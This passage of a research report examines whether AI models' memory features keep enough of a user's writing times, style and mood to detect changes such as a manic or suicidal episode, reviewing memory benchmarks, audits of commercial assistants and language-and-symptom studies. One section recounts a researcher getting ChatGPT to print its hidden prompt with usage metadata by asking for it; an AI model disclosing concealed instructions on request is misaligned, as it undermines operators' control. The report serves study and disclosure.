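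Facts can also go out of date without anyone contradicting them. *STALE* (Chao, Bai et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who cycles to work and months later mentions breaking a leg playing basketball. The user never mentions giving up cycling, but an assistant asked for a commuting plan should not suggest the bike. The benchmark has 400 such cases with three questions each. The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% right when given the whole conversation. Among five existing memory systems, LightMem scored 17.8% and the other four scored below 10%.

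Those low scores are partly due to the model the memory systems ran on. All five used GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model that scored only 8.7% when it read the conversations directly, in shortened form. Models newer than those in the study may also do better. LightMem often found the old entries that new information had made obsolete, but it marked only 3.3% of them as needing an update. Chao and colleagues built a prototype that decides at the time of writing whether each old entry still holds, and it reached 68% with the same small model.

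Kwon saw something similar on a smaller scale. Both products updated Alice's status when a user corrected it within the session. When the correction came in a conversation the products never processed, they kept the old status in all four sessions, with no sign that it was out of date.

These experiments all concern facts that a user has stated, and none tests whether a model can detect that the user has changed. A model that loses a cue from the sentence it is rewriting will probably also lose patterns that no sentence describes, such as the hours at which the nurse writes. This is an inference from the results, and nobody measured it.

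### Asking the writer to store emotion and style

Perhaps memory writers drop mood and manner only because nobody asks for them. Some prompts even ask for the opposite. The one in *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalized models, requests "a factual, neutral summary" of each conversation. The daily summary in *MemUse* (2026) is one short, neutral sentence that leaves out small talk. A different prompt would produce a different memory, and researchers have published several that ask for exactly what these leave out:

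- The instructions that Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit (2026), in *Beyond the Context Window*, gave to mem0 ask for "Emotional states and reactions" and for the exact dates of events.
- Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DimMem*, ask for long-term habits and for "interaction style, or writing style".
- The memory in *PsyProbe* (2026), a counseling system, stores each emotion with its trigger as a short phrase.
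- The prompt in *Generation-Based and Emotion-Reflected Memory Update* (2026) tells the writer to add the cause of an emotion when the notes lack it, but never to add an emotion that the speaker did not express.
- In *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a field study of a chatbot for managing stress, the writer summarizes all of a participant's earlier chats in one paragraph that includes the "emotional trajectory".

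This objection is partly right. With such a prompt, the nurse's memory might read "anxious about work since the rota changed; writes short messages in lower case". In her manic week, a model with this memory could well detect that sixty long, exuberant messages do not fit. A good description of someone's style is a crude baseline, but it may be enough to catch a large change.

The memory is much less useful for anything subtler. "Anxious about work" does not show whether the nurse was anxious in four of her last forty conversations or in thirty. It also leaves out how much her anxiety varied, so a steady low worry looks the same as rare panic attacks, and without dates it could describe last week or last spring. Her brother could have the same entry, and, as with "often writes late at night", nobody could tell from it whether an anxious week was unusual for either of them.

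A model that looks for emotions when writing a memory adds an entry when it finds one and usually adds nothing when it doesn't. The memory then contains the anxious conversations but not the number of ordinary ones, so nobody can calculate how often the user is anxious.

Something similar happens with style. Qiu and colleagues prompt the model to record writing style but to skip greetings, thanks and small talk. For the retired teacher, who always writes "please" and "thank you", the model might still record "writes politely, in full paragraphs". But if the teacher stopped saying thank you one month, the new conversations would contain nothing to extract, and the old entry would stay as it was.

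Asking the model to store a detail doesn't guarantee that it will, either. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit asked for exact dates, but the memory retrieved for one user's museum visits was "Interested in art-themed day trips". Asked how many days had passed between two visits, the model with this memory answered zero, while a model that read the full transcript correctly answered seven. Another user, who took yoga classes to help with anxiety, had gone from two a week to three. A baseline should record that kind of increase, but the retrieved memory still listed two.

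Overall, on their two tests of detailed recall, the model with the full transcript got 82.4% and 92.9% right, while the model with mem0's notes got 49.0% and 57.7%. The gap was much smaller on a third test, about users' lasting preferences and habits, where the scores were 69.8% and 62.5%. The notes were about one thirty-fifth the length of the conversations, and a small model, GPT-5-nano, wrote them, so a stronger model might have kept more. A full transcript also helps only if the model reading it can use it. A weaker model given the full transcripts in the first test got 48.2%, slightly less than the model with notes.

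The emotional memory benchmark *MemEmo* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five memory systems on extracting emotions, updating them, answering questions about them and spotting contradictions. None scored above 45% overall. *Can Agents Relive Past Experiences?* (2026) points out that a system can name the right emotion without recalling the right event, because different events can involve the same emotion. This matters a lot for a baseline, since a feeling attached to the wrong event will usually have the wrong date too.

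A developer could have a model rate the nurse's mood after every conversation, including calm ones, and store each rating with its date. Liu and colleagues already use a three-point scale for the intensity of an emotion. Such ratings would have a level, a spread and dates, but they would be a feature series, even if the product called them memories. *MEM-STRESS* does part of this. Besides the summary paragraph, its memory includes how the participant's current data differ from their average since the study began. But those data, such as sleep and heart rate, come from a wearable device, and the conversations are still stored as a paragraph.

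### An experiment that would settle the question

No published experiment from 2026 appears to compare transcripts with summaries for noticing a change in a user's mood or state. The closest is the benchmark in *A-MBER* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026). An invented student talks to a teacher or counselor over many sessions, and a model has to work out how the student feels at one chosen moment, when a polite reply may hide disappointment. The model sees one of five inputs: the nearby messages, the long history, retrieved memories, a structured memory, or only the relevant evidence.

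Wen and colleagues, who work partly for a company that develops a memory system, conclude that memory helps by selecting relevant history, not just by supplying more of it. If so, a good summary could sometimes be better than a transcript for reading someone's mood. But the benchmark tests whether a model can identify what the student feels now, and a model could do that perfectly without establishing whether the feeling is unusual for this student. *ES-MemEval* (2026) follows 18 users whose states change over several sessions, but it tests question answering, summaries and dialogue.

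A direct test would need a few hundred people who already use an assistant often and agree to share a year of conversations. They would answer a short mood questionnaire every week. Some would have bipolar disorder, and clinicians who had not seen the conversations would record when their episodes began. From each person's transcript, the researchers would make five records of the past:

- an ordinary assistant memory
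- a memory from a prompt that asks for emotion and style
- the same memory with every earlier version kept and dated
- a feature series of message times, lengths, style and topics
- the full transcript, with software that lets the model count and average

Each week, the same model would receive one of these records and that week's messages, and would rate how unusual the week was for that person. A sixth condition would provide only the week's messages, because some episodes are obvious without a baseline. The researchers would set each condition's threshold for raising an alarm so that all six produced the same number of false alarms, perhaps one per user per year. They could then compare how many real changes each condition caught, and how early.

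The study would need about 90 episodes per method to distinguish a method that catches 30% of episodes from one that catches 50%, at conventional error rates, if each method were tested on different people. It would need fewer because every method would be tested on the same people. Vazquez-Montes and colleagues had 53 manic episodes from 146 patients, so a study of this size is realistic.

If the memory with emotion and style detected about as many changes as the feature series, and just as early, a well-written summary would be a good enough baseline. If the condition without history did equally well, the provider would not need a baseline.

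A faster version could use matched pairs like those in LAPSE. The researchers would write one week of short messages sent at 3 a.m. and two histories to precede it. Both histories would contain the same facts: a hospital job, Spanish lessons and a sister nearby. In one, the user has always written this way, and in the other, always in full paragraphs after breakfast. If a memory writer produced the same notes from both histories, no model reading those notes could tell which user had changed. This version would take days instead of a year, but it could not show whether such a change has anything to do with illness.

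## Audits of the memories that deployed assistants keep

The experiments so far used conversations that researchers wrote themselves. To learn what a commercial assistant stores about real people, researchers need real memories, which companies don't publish. But European data protection law lets people request a copy of the data a company holds about them, which they can then donate to researchers.

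*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the exported ChatGPT histories of 80 people, mostly in Europe and the United States. Each had at least 100 conversations and at least 90 days of use. ChatGPT saved memories through an internal tool called "bio", which left a trace in the export every time it ran. From those traces, the researchers recovered 2,050 memory entries for 65 of the 80 people, along with the message that led to each one.

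ChatGPT wrote nearly all of these entries without being asked. Only 84 of them (4%) followed a message with a phrase such as "remember" or "add to memory". Two analyses of a larger collection, donated by about 1,200 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, found similar shares. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, also searched for keywords and found that 95% of entries were automatic. Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, had a language model judge 12,112 entries and got 99.4%. The keyword searches probably overcount requests, because some messages use "remember" or "note that" in another sense. By any of these figures, what a memory contains depends almost entirely on the memory writer's criteria.

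Dash and colleagues examined conversations containing 22,971 messages, about one in eleven of which led to a memory entry. That overstates the overall rate, because they counted only conversations that had produced at least one entry. In the larger collection, about 4% of conversations produced any entries, although some of the others took place before ChatGPT had a memory or while the user had it switched off.

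Skipping ten messages out of eleven is sensible when the memory is meant to help the user. When the nurse asks for the past tense of *tener*, the assistant has nothing new to note about her. But a behavioral baseline needs the length, style and time of all eleven messages.

### Lasting goals and passing moods

Dash and colleagues also used GPT-4o to label the entries with seven categories of mental state from psychology. They found psychological content in 52% of entries. Of those, 73% recorded a desire, 16% an intention, 14% an emotion and 11% a belief. An entry could fall into more than one category.

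The researchers conclude that ChatGPT's memory favors lasting information about users over temporary information. They use a scale from personality psychology that runs from states to traits, with "characteristic adaptations" in between. These are the goals, plans and values that guide a person for months or years. Desires and intentions belong in this middle group, while emotions are states. They think the product's purpose explains the focus on lasting information, since a person's goals are more useful than their mood on one evening when an assistant is helping them with a long project.

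The percentages imply about 150 entries that include an emotion, or slightly more than two for each person who had a memory. Two entries are too few to show how much someone's mood usually varies. They may also be vague. One describes a user as feeling lonely "at times", which could mean once a month or every night.

This conclusion has a gap, though, because the researchers did not count how often people expressed desires and emotions in the conversations. People mostly open ChatGPT because they want something, so a memory writer that picked messages at random might also record far more desires than emotions. Some desires are also short-lived. Someone who wants to learn the accordion in January may have forgotten about it by March.

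Zaman and Hoque compared the health disclosures in conversations with those in memory. They used one model to classify both, and grouped the memory entries by conversation. Symptoms and other physical states made up 16% of the health disclosures in conversations but only 4% of those in memory. Details such as age and occupation, given as context for a health question, made up about 40% in conversations and 62% in memory.

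This supports the idea that passing states drop out, but the fall is probably smaller than it looks. The model put 41% of the memory records in a health category but rated 82% of them as free of personal health data, and these figures cannot both be right. As a share of everything in each set, symptoms fell by about half, from about 3.4% of conversations to 1.8% of memory records, rather than by three quarters.

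When assistants do save a symptom, they sometimes record it as a lasting condition. In an example from Zaman and Hoque, a user asked about a passing illness, and the assistant then recorded that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough". This resembles the change from "is working" to "works" in the LAPSE benchmark, but it happened in a product that people were using. Zaman and Hoque don't report how often it happened.

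Garimella found 84 entries in ChatGPT's memory, from 46 people, about matters such as an active mental-health crisis, addiction, trauma or financial distress. An assistant that reads such an entry can be more careful in later conversations, even without a baseline. But these made up 0.7% of the entries in what Garimella describes as a first pass over the data. About 65% held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working style.

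### Accurate entries and what they leave out

Most of the entries were faithful to what people had written. Dash and colleagues found that, on average, 84% of the words in an entry appeared somewhere in the user's history. A long history contains most common words, so high overlap is easy to get. The figure fell to 47% when they compared each entry only with the message that led to it.

In a stricter test, GPT-4o judged whether each entry followed from the user's history. It rated 77% of entries as stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences, and 9% as having weak or no support. Some of that 9% came from uploaded files that GPT-4o could not see. In other cases, ChatGPT had inferred slightly too much. When one user asked for bands like Nirvana, it recorded that the user likes Nirvana, which is a fair guess but could be wrong if the user was making a playlist for someone else.

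The nurse's entries would score well on both tests, even in her manic week, because the tests check whether each entry can be traced to messages. A test of a baseline would instead check whether someone could recover the pattern of the messages from the entries.

One experiment by Dash and colleagues comes closer to this. They trained open models to imitate ChatGPT's memory writer and then ran them on thousands of messages, most of which had not led to an entry. They compared the two sets of notes with a score that is 0 when one set adds nothing to the other and approaches 1 when everything in it is new. The imitators' notes scored about 0.46 against ChatGPT's entries, and ChatGPT's entries scored about 0.1 against the imitators' notes. So the messages contained a lot more that a memory writer could have recorded. But even the fuller set consisted of statements about users, with no figures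 for how often or when they wrote.

### Five assistants in the summer of 2026

The donated files cover one product and one design. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested five assistants in June and July 2026: ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and the companion app Replika. The researchers invented two people, each with 83 personal facts such as a medical condition, a salary and a family history. Software posing as these people chatted with the assistants on free accounts. It mentioned the facts while asking for help with ordinary tasks, and never asked the assistant to remember anything.

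The researchers then deleted the chats but kept the memory. They checked the page where users can view their memory, asked the assistant what it remembered in general, and then asked about each fact in turn. The table gives the share of the 83 facts that they found. The first column counts a fact if any of the three methods revealed it.

| Assistant | Found by any method | Visible on the memory page | Listed in answer to a general question |
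|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 81% | 40% | 31% |
| Replika | 59% | 39% | 42% |
| Copilot | 40% | 0% | 18% |
| Gemini | 34% | 0% | 17% |
| Claude | 31% | 25% | 6% |

The products differ too much to generalize about how many facts an assistant keeps. For example, ChatGPT stored 91% of the health facts, while Claude stored few facts overall but all the financial ones.

The assistants also stored more than they showed, so a user who finds only a job and some hobbies on the memory page can't be sure that nothing else is there. A product could also keep behavioral signals without showing them. The audit can't show whether any do, because all 83 items were facts about a person's life. One was how often the person drinks alcohol, but none was about when or how the person writes. ChatGPT's 81% is a good score for remembering facts, but it doesn't measure how much of a behavioral baseline ChatGPT keeps.

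The evidence is limited to two invented people and one summer, and the products have already changed. Google now lists a help page on viewing and managing a memory summary in Gemini, so the zero in the table may be out of date. Gemini uses past chats by default, according to Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features*, and users can open a temporary chat to keep a conversation from influencing later ones.

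Gemini also lets people bring their history from another assistant. According to Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*, users can either paste in a summary of their preferences, written by the old assistant, or upload a file of their full chat history. The summary would cover the nurse's job and her Spanish, while the file would contain her old messages. Somebody could build a baseline from those messages if the file included their times, as ChatGPT's exports do.

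*llm-memory*, a collection of posts by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), reproduces a prompt that Anthropic offers for moving to Claude from another assistant. The prompt is better than most memory instructions in some ways, since it asks the old assistant for the date of each memory and for the user's own words where possible. Its list of what to include covers instructions, personal details, projects, tools and preferences, but not the hours at which someone writes or the usual length of their messages.

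### ChatGPT's memory since June 2026

ChatGPT's first memory feature, from April 2024, saved notes during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process called "dreaming" that writes memories from past chats. A much-improved version, released in June 2026, became the basis of the whole system. A process that reads many chats together could detect habits that can't be detected from one chat at a time, such as that tonight is the nurse's fourth late night this week. OpenAI has not said whether dreaming counts such repetitions.

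OpenAI tests the system against its three goals for memory, which are carrying context forward, following preferences, and staying current. A model has to answer questions that depend on something the user said earlier, such as which camera they own. It might have to suggest meals for someone who once said they were vegetarian, and it gets questions whose answers change with time. In each case, a good score means the assistant gave the right answer. It would get no credit for noticing a change in the user's behavior, such as starting to ask questions at 4 a.m.

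The system rewrites its memories to keep them current. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. Without this update, the assistant might suggest takeaway in Singapore to someone who has been home for weeks. For a single event, the rewriting also helps a behavioral baseline, because the new version has a date, and a trip abroad could explain a week of messages at odd hours.

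The same process does more damage to records of habits. Suppose the memory notes that the retired teacher writes after breakfast, and the teacher then spends a month awake at night. A system that tries to keep its summary current should change the entry to "often writes at night". The night messages then match the memory, which no longer records the old habit. A baseline that software recalculates every week has the same fault.

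Keeping old versions would largely solve this. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page from October 2026, mentions version history on some plans for saved memories, the older list of separate notes, but not for the newer summary. OpenAI describes the summary as a high-level view that may leave out details, so saving weekly copies would preserve only part of what the system uses.

Temporary chats neither create nor update memories. They are useful for anyone who wants to ask about a rash without hearing about it again, but they leave gaps in the record, and the gaps are unlikely to be random. If the nurse used temporary chats only when she felt worst, her record would consist of her better days. (OpenAI says it may still use limited context from such chats in rare, high-risk situations, through a safety system separate from memory.)

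The new design is also harder to audit. Zaman and Hoque report that by September 2026, ChatGPT's data export no longer seemed to contain memory entries. If so, researchers can't repeat Dash and colleagues' study in the same way on the current system.

### Claude's memory since August 2026

Claude used to summarize a user's chats once a day. Since August 2026, it has written its memory during the conversation, as a set of short files on separate topics. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved to September, Claude takes this into account in the next chat, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Each project also has a separate memory. This keeps a novel apart from a tax return, but it would also split the nurse's record in two if she practiced Spanish in a project and did everything else outside it.

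By default, Claude does not store information about sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics. Many people would choose this, and it prevents an assistant from bringing up someone's depression while helping with a cover letter. But it also excludes the facts that would help most in noticing an illness. If the nurse mentioned that she had slept two hours a night for a week and felt wonderful, Claude would probably treat that as health information and not store it.

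Users can let Claude store sensitive topics, and Claude then shows a notice each time it saves one. It does not search earlier chats for them. People may well turn the setting on because they have become ill and are tired of explaining it, so the record would then begin in a bad period and include nothing from when they were well. If they later turn the setting off, Anthropic deletes the sensitive items Claude saved.

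Claude's users can read, edit and delete every file, and people should be able to correct mistakes in what a company's software has written about them. But a person whose behavior has changed can also change the record of how they used to behave. In her manic week, the nurse might rewrite her work file to describe the chain of language schools as an established business, and Claude would treat it as one from the next chat on. There may be no record of the edit. On Team and Enterprise plans, for instance, Anthropic's audit logs do not include changes that individual members make to their memories.

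Claude's older summary dropped information from deleted chats, but the new topic files keep it until the user removes it separately. If the nurse deleted an embarrassing late-night conversation, Claude might still remember the business idea from it, but the time and style of her messages would be gone. Incognito chats enter neither the memory nor the chat history, so they leave the same kind of gap as ChatGPT's temporary chats.

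### Usage figures in ChatGPT's prompt

The strongest evidence against this report's title comes from ChatGPT itself. In May 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger described, in *How ChatGPT Remembers You*, what ChatGPT printed when he asked it for the hidden text at the start of his chats. Besides the usual facts about him, there was a section headed "User Interaction Metadata", with 17 items in the web version. Several of these are behavioral signals:

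- the average length of his messages (176.1, with no unit given)
- the average depth of his conversations (1.6)
- the hour of the day where he was
- the number of days he had been active in the last 1, 7 and 30 days
- the top topic of his last eight messages

Another section listed about 40 recent chats, with the time of every message he typed. The times were to the second for the five newest chats and to the hour for the rest.

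*What LLMs Know About Their Users* (Schneier, 2025) quotes in full a similar list that Simon Willison got from his own account. His average message length was 3,957, his average conversation depth was 2.5, and image creation accounted for 29% of his last 121 messages. So at that time ChatGPT was counting how people used it and giving the results to the model.

The activity figures allow a rough comparison of a person with their own past. Rehberger's account had been active on 6 of the last 7 days and 12 of the last 30, which leaves 6 of the 23 days before that week. Its use had therefore risen from about one day in four to nearly every day, presumably because he was investigating the assistant. A model that read the same figures for the nurse could detect a similar rise, but the figures would not show whether she had busy weeks like this every month.

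The average message length is much less useful. Suppose the nurse has sent 2,000 messages averaging 60 characters, then sends 420 messages twice as long during her manic week. Her overall average rises from 60 to about 70. A model that receives only the new average at the start of the next chat can't detect the rise from the previous week or determine whether the average often changes by 10. With a longer history, the same week would barely change the average.

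OpenAI would need to store very little more to fix this. If it kept each week's average together with the number of messages behind it, two of these records would be enough to recover the week in between:

(2,420 × 70.4 − 2,000 × 60) / 420 = 120

Twelve such weeks would form a feature series, giving the nurse a level and a spread. Each update to a single running average overwrites the last value, so earlier values are lost unless somebody saves them.

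The list of recent chats has a different weakness, which is that it covers less time when the user writes more. At 2.5 messages per chat, Willison's average, 40 chats hold about 100 messages. That covers ten days if the nurse sends ten messages a day, but less than two if she sends sixty a night, so within two nights of the change the list would contain only her manic messages. A list that kept a fixed number of weeks would not have this problem.

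Rehberger checked only two accounts, and the information came from the model's own description of its prompt, which is not always reliable. One ChatGPT printout listed three "memory-wipe events" that had never happened. Willison's list had him active on 8 of the last 7 days, and the section included a warning that the figures might be imprecise. Willison's request also named the section headings, so the match with Rehberger's headings proves little. But the request did not mention any of the figures, and a model is unlikely to have invented the same kinds of figures for both people.

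ChatGPT's current prompt may no longer include these figures, or may include better ones. In July 2025 a reader of Schneier's blog reported that ChatGPT now refused to print these sections, and OpenAI has since replaced the memory system.

### Searching past chats

Paid Claude plans give more direct access to past conversations, because Claude can search the transcripts themselves. In September 2025, Willison asked Claude to list its tools and found two that do this. One searches past conversations for relevant material. The other retrieves recent chats in chronological order and can limit them to those before or after a given date.

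With the second tool, the nurse could ask Claude to read some of her chats from last spring and tell her whether she writes differently now. Claude would have her own writing from both periods, including the missing punctuation that no memory entry records. This comparison might work quite well for detecting a large change, and it needs no baseline prepared in advance.

It would be much less reliable for a small change. Ten chats from April can show roughly how she wrote, but measuring how much her share of late-night chats varied would require counting every chat from those weeks. The first tool is even less suited to this because it searches by subject. A search for "sleep" would return the chats in which she mentioned sleep but miss the forty nights when she was awake at 3 a.m. practising verbs.

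The search also leaves out incognito and deleted chats, and it keeps projects separate from other chats. Its most important limitation is that someone has to think to ask. Anthropic presents the feature as a way to find an old discussion or continue a project, and a person who is becoming manic may be the least likely to wonder whether her messages have changed.

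## Studies that track people's writing over time

An assistant that can search past chats could compare the nurse's messages this week with those from last spring. That would help only if people's writing changes when their condition does. Researchers have looked for such changes in diaries, therapy messages, texts and social media posts. They usually turn the writing into numbers and compare those with symptom scores or hospital records.

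### What software measures in writing

Many studies count words. Function words, such as "the", "but" and "I", hold a sentence together. They appear in writing on any topic and people choose them without much thought, so researchers rely on them heavily when trying to identify who wrote an anonymous text. Psychologists are most interested in "I", "me" and "my", which people with depression or anxiety tend to use more than others do.

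Other measures count emotion words, using lists for categories such as anger or sadness. The best-known program for this is Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC). The counts leave out context, so "I'd kill for a coffee" may count as anger. Sentence length is simpler to measure, but it depends on punctuation. The nurse uses none, so software would probably treat each of her messages as one sentence.

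Newer methods use embeddings. An embedding is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a language model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Software usually compares two embeddings, a and b, by the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. Researchers can measure coherence by averaging the similarity between each sentence and the next. In the nurse's manic week, her jump from Spanish verbs to a chain of language schools would lower her coherence score, but so would practicing verbs and then asking for a lasagna recipe on an ordinary evening. Embeddings also mix topic, style and mood, which makes it hard to explain why a particular week looks unusual.

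### A diary study of 238 people

The diary study by V Ganesan and colleagues is the most direct test of whether changes in a person show up in their language. For up to 90 days, 238 people from a World Trade Center health program recorded a daily video diary and filled in a questionnaire about symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Their average age was 60, 84% were men, and they earned $5 for each day they completed.

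Software transcribed the videos into 17,051 diaries, about 72 per person. The average diary had about 650 words, roughly six times what the nurse types to her assistant on a normal day. The questionnaire gave each day a severity score from 1 to 5.

The researchers turned each transcript into an embedding with RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, and trained a simple regression to estimate that day's score. Their main comparison used 20 people, chosen to cover the range from mild to severe symptoms. They measured success with two correlations. The between-person correlation compares people's average estimates with their true averages, and the within-person correlation compares each person's daily estimates with their true daily scores, then averages the results across people.

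| What the model had to estimate | Between-person correlation | Within-person correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Later days of people in its training data | .962 | .297 |
| Days of new people | .450 | .285 |
| Later days of new people | .468 | .214 |

The .962 is less impressive than it looks because the model had already learned from about two months of these people's diaries and scores. It only had to recognize the speaker and reproduce that person's usual score. A system that ignored the diaries and repeated each person's past average would probably do about as well, but it would never detect a change.

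A within-person correlation of .297 means that the estimates account for about 9% of the day-to-day variation in symptoms. This is modest, given that the diary questions were much more revealing than anything an assistant would normally ask. One question was whether the person had felt on guard that day, which most people don't mention when they want help with a spreadsheet. The symptom questionnaire included almost the same question.

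Combining all people and days into one figure hides the problem. The overall correlation for later days of known people was .655, which suggests that the model follows symptoms fairly well. The usual test of such models can also mislead. When the researchers set aside a random 30% of diaries, the model's average error was 0.52 points, better than the 0.66 from always guessing the average. When they set aside whole people instead, the error was 0.76, worse than the 0.62 from guessing. A provider that relied on the random-diary test could release a detector that did worse than a constant guess for new users.

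The table also gives a rough check of how much a person's own history helps. On later days, the between-person correlation was .468 for new people and .962 for known people, while the within-person correlation was .214 for new people and .297 for known people. So the history helped mostly with the person's usual level. With 20 people, the smaller, within-person difference could be due to chance.

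### Longer histories and plain averages

V Ganesan and colleagues then used all 238 people in a different task, predicting the next day's score from the diaries so far. They varied the history from one day to 32. For new people, every extension reduced the error. For later days of known people, the error fell at first and then leveled off. For later days of new people, the error was lowest with a moderate history and rose with a longer one.

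The researchers also compared three ways of using the history. The first averaged the embeddings from all days into one. The second gave each day its own weights, so yesterday could count for more than last week. The third was a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, which could learn how the content of one day affects the meaning of another.

Separate weights did best for new people in the period the training data covered, and the transformer was clearly best for later days of known people. For later days of new people, the plain average did best and the transformer did worst. With 128 numbers per day and a history of 32 days, the average needs 128 weights and the method with separate weights needs 4,096, so the average is less likely to fit quirks of the people in the training data.

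This result narrows the case against summaries. An average of 32 days is a coarse summary that discards the order of the days and every event in them, yet it gave the best predictions for the people about whom the model had the least information. A provider might do well to keep such an average for a new user.

But assistants' summaries leave out most of the uneventful days that this average includes. A single average also has the same weakness as ChatGPT's running average of message length, so a baseline would still need a series of dated averages.

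Long-term users are more like the known people in the study, for whom the more detailed method worked better. In another test, the researchers compressed each day's embedding to between 8 and 1,024 numbers. Predictions for new people were best with 64 to 128 numbers per day, while predictions for known people kept improving up to about 512. Fine detail in someone's language seems useful mainly to a system that has already learned from that person.

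### Therapy messages

People type to a therapist much as they type to an assistant, though about different things. *Linguistic measures of psychological distance track symptom levels and treatment outcomes* (Nook, Hull and colleagues, 2022) analyzed more than 1.2 million messages between 6,229 clients and their therapists on Talkspace, a text-based therapy service. Clients filled in questionnaires about depression and anxiety every three weeks. The researchers explored the data from about 3,700 clients, then registered their hypotheses and analysis before repeating the analysis on the other 2,500.

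They measured linguistic distance, which is the extent to which someone writes about other people and other times. It is the average of two proportions:

social distance = pronouns other than "I", "me" and "my" / all pronouns

temporal distance = past and future verbs / all verbs with a tense

"I feel tired and I hate my shifts" scores 0 on both measures, while "We went to Seville and she sang" scores 1. The idea comes from laboratory studies in which people managed bad feelings better when they described them from a distance.

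Clients wrote with slightly more distance over the course of therapy, while their symptoms fell. Clients who wrote with more distance also had milder symptoms on average. The link also held within individual clients, but it was very small. When a client's distance rose by one standard deviation, their symptoms fell by about a twentieth of a standard deviation.

In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Estimate Clinically Relevant Psychological Constructs*, Abdou, Sahi and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate the distance in the same clients' messages, rather than counting words, using the exploratory part of the data. The within-person link barely changed, although the model rated some messages more sensibly. For example, word counts give the maximum score to a message about a wonderful concert "we" went to tonight, because it is in the past tense and has no "I", even though the writer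 is still excited.

*The valence of client and therapist language reflects symptom changes* (Vartiainen, Hull and Nook, 2026) tests 13 measures of how positive or negative clients' messages were, ranging from word lists to a language model. The table shows the strength of the link with symptoms in all three studies, in standard deviations and ignoring the sign.

| What the researchers measured | Between people | Within a person |
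|---|---|---|
| Distance, by counting words (Nook and colleagues) | 0.20 to 0.21 | 0.04 to 0.06 |
| Distance, rated by a language model (Abdou and colleagues) | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Positive or negative tone, 13 measures (Vartiainen and colleagues) | 0.18 to 0.40 | 0.09 at most |

These results come from the same clients, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate studies would be. The within-person figures may also be too low, because more than half of the clients completed only three questionnaires and nearly all the rest completed four, which is very little data for measuring how a person changes. Still, the PTSD study had about 72 days per person, and its within-person result was also much weaker than its between-person result.

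More encouragingly, Vartiainen and colleagues found in an exploratory analysis that more positive language tended to come before an improvement in symptoms, as an early warning sign would have to. Nook and colleagues grouped clients by how their language developed. Groups based on pronouns differed in how severe their symptoms were but not in how much they improved, while groups based on verb tense differed in improvement but not in their symptoms at the start. The researchers suggest that pronouns may reflect a trait and tense a changing state. If so, although the pronoun "I" is the best-known sign of depression in language, a system designed to detect change should give more weight to tense.

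Evidence from outside therapy is weaker. *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms* tested linguistic distance in short pieces that people wrote about themselves. Linguistic distance had a small correlation with current depression in both of the paper's studies (−.16 and −.11) but did not predict later depression once the researchers controlled for current symptoms. Human ratings of how positive the pieces were did predict later depression.

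The therapists' side of the conversation may be more informative than the clients'. Vartiainen and colleagues found within-person links of up to 0.13 between a therapist's tone and the client's symptoms, compared with 0.09 for the client's own tone. Abdou and colleagues found a link of 0.16 for how strongly a therapist encouraged the client to step back from a problem. A therapist who knows a client responds to things that word counts don't measure. But the therapists' encouragement rose steadily during treatment while symptoms fell, so part of that link may reflect the passage of time.

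Averages over three weeks could also blur a sudden change. *What Words Reveal About Mental Health* (Šutar, Kolenik and colleagues, 2025) examined the daily diaries of 27 psychiatric inpatients. It compared 117 language features in the days before and after each of 102 turning points in therapy, which clinicians had identified from a separate questionnaire. In the five-day comparison, average sentence length changed most often, at 19 of the turning points, and pronoun use changed at 15.

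Those counts are close to what chance would produce. The researchers accepted any change with a p-value below 0.15, so a feature with no connection to therapy would appear to change at up to about 15 of 102 turning points. With 117 features, some would reach 19 by chance. The direction of the changes is also weak evidence. Sentences became shorter in 15 cases and longer in 4, which is a hint, but pronoun use fell in 8 cases and rose in 7. Across the whole group, negative emotion words decreased over five days and increased over seven. The researchers did not separate turning points that were improvements from those that were setbacks.

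### Texts and posts before a crisis

A severe crisis might change someone's writing more than a slow improvement in therapy does. For *Can Text Messages Identify Suicide Risk in Real Time?* (2020), Glenn and colleagues collected 189,478 text messages from 33 people who had attempted suicide, or about 5,700 each. The participants identified the dates of their attempts and of lower-risk periods, such as times when they had suicidal thoughts but did not act on them. Software scored the messages for self-focus, emotional tone and social engagement.

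This design suits the question well because it compares each person's crisis with their own other bad periods instead of with ordinary life. The Association for Psychological Science's *New Research Finds Text Messages Can Help Predict Suicide Attempts* reports that anger rose and positive emotion fell more in the days before an attempt than at other times. But the participants had to date these periods from memory, and because all of them had made an attempt, the study can't show how often the same pattern occurs in people who never attempt suicide.

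*In their own words* (Treves, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) uses far more text from far fewer people. It examined five adolescents who were hospitalized in a suicidal crisis while an app was recording what they typed on their phones. The app collected an average of 21,000 entries per person, mostly about four to seven words long. The researchers compared the last ten days before hospitalization with each adolescent's own average.

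In four of the five, both suicide-related language and negative messages increased. Suicide-related language rose most in the five days before the hospital stay, and in one case it was 11 times the usual level the day before. Negative messages increased earlier and by less. Both also rose at times when no hospital stay followed. The researchers chose these five from the 223 adolescents in the larger project because they had gone into hospital, so nobody knows how many of the others would have shown the same increases.

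Suicide-related words are also rare and often harmless. In *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, they appeared in 0.06% to 0.39% of entries, depending on the dataset, and most did not express a current wish to die. Because these words are so rare, a few jokes can double a person's daily rate.

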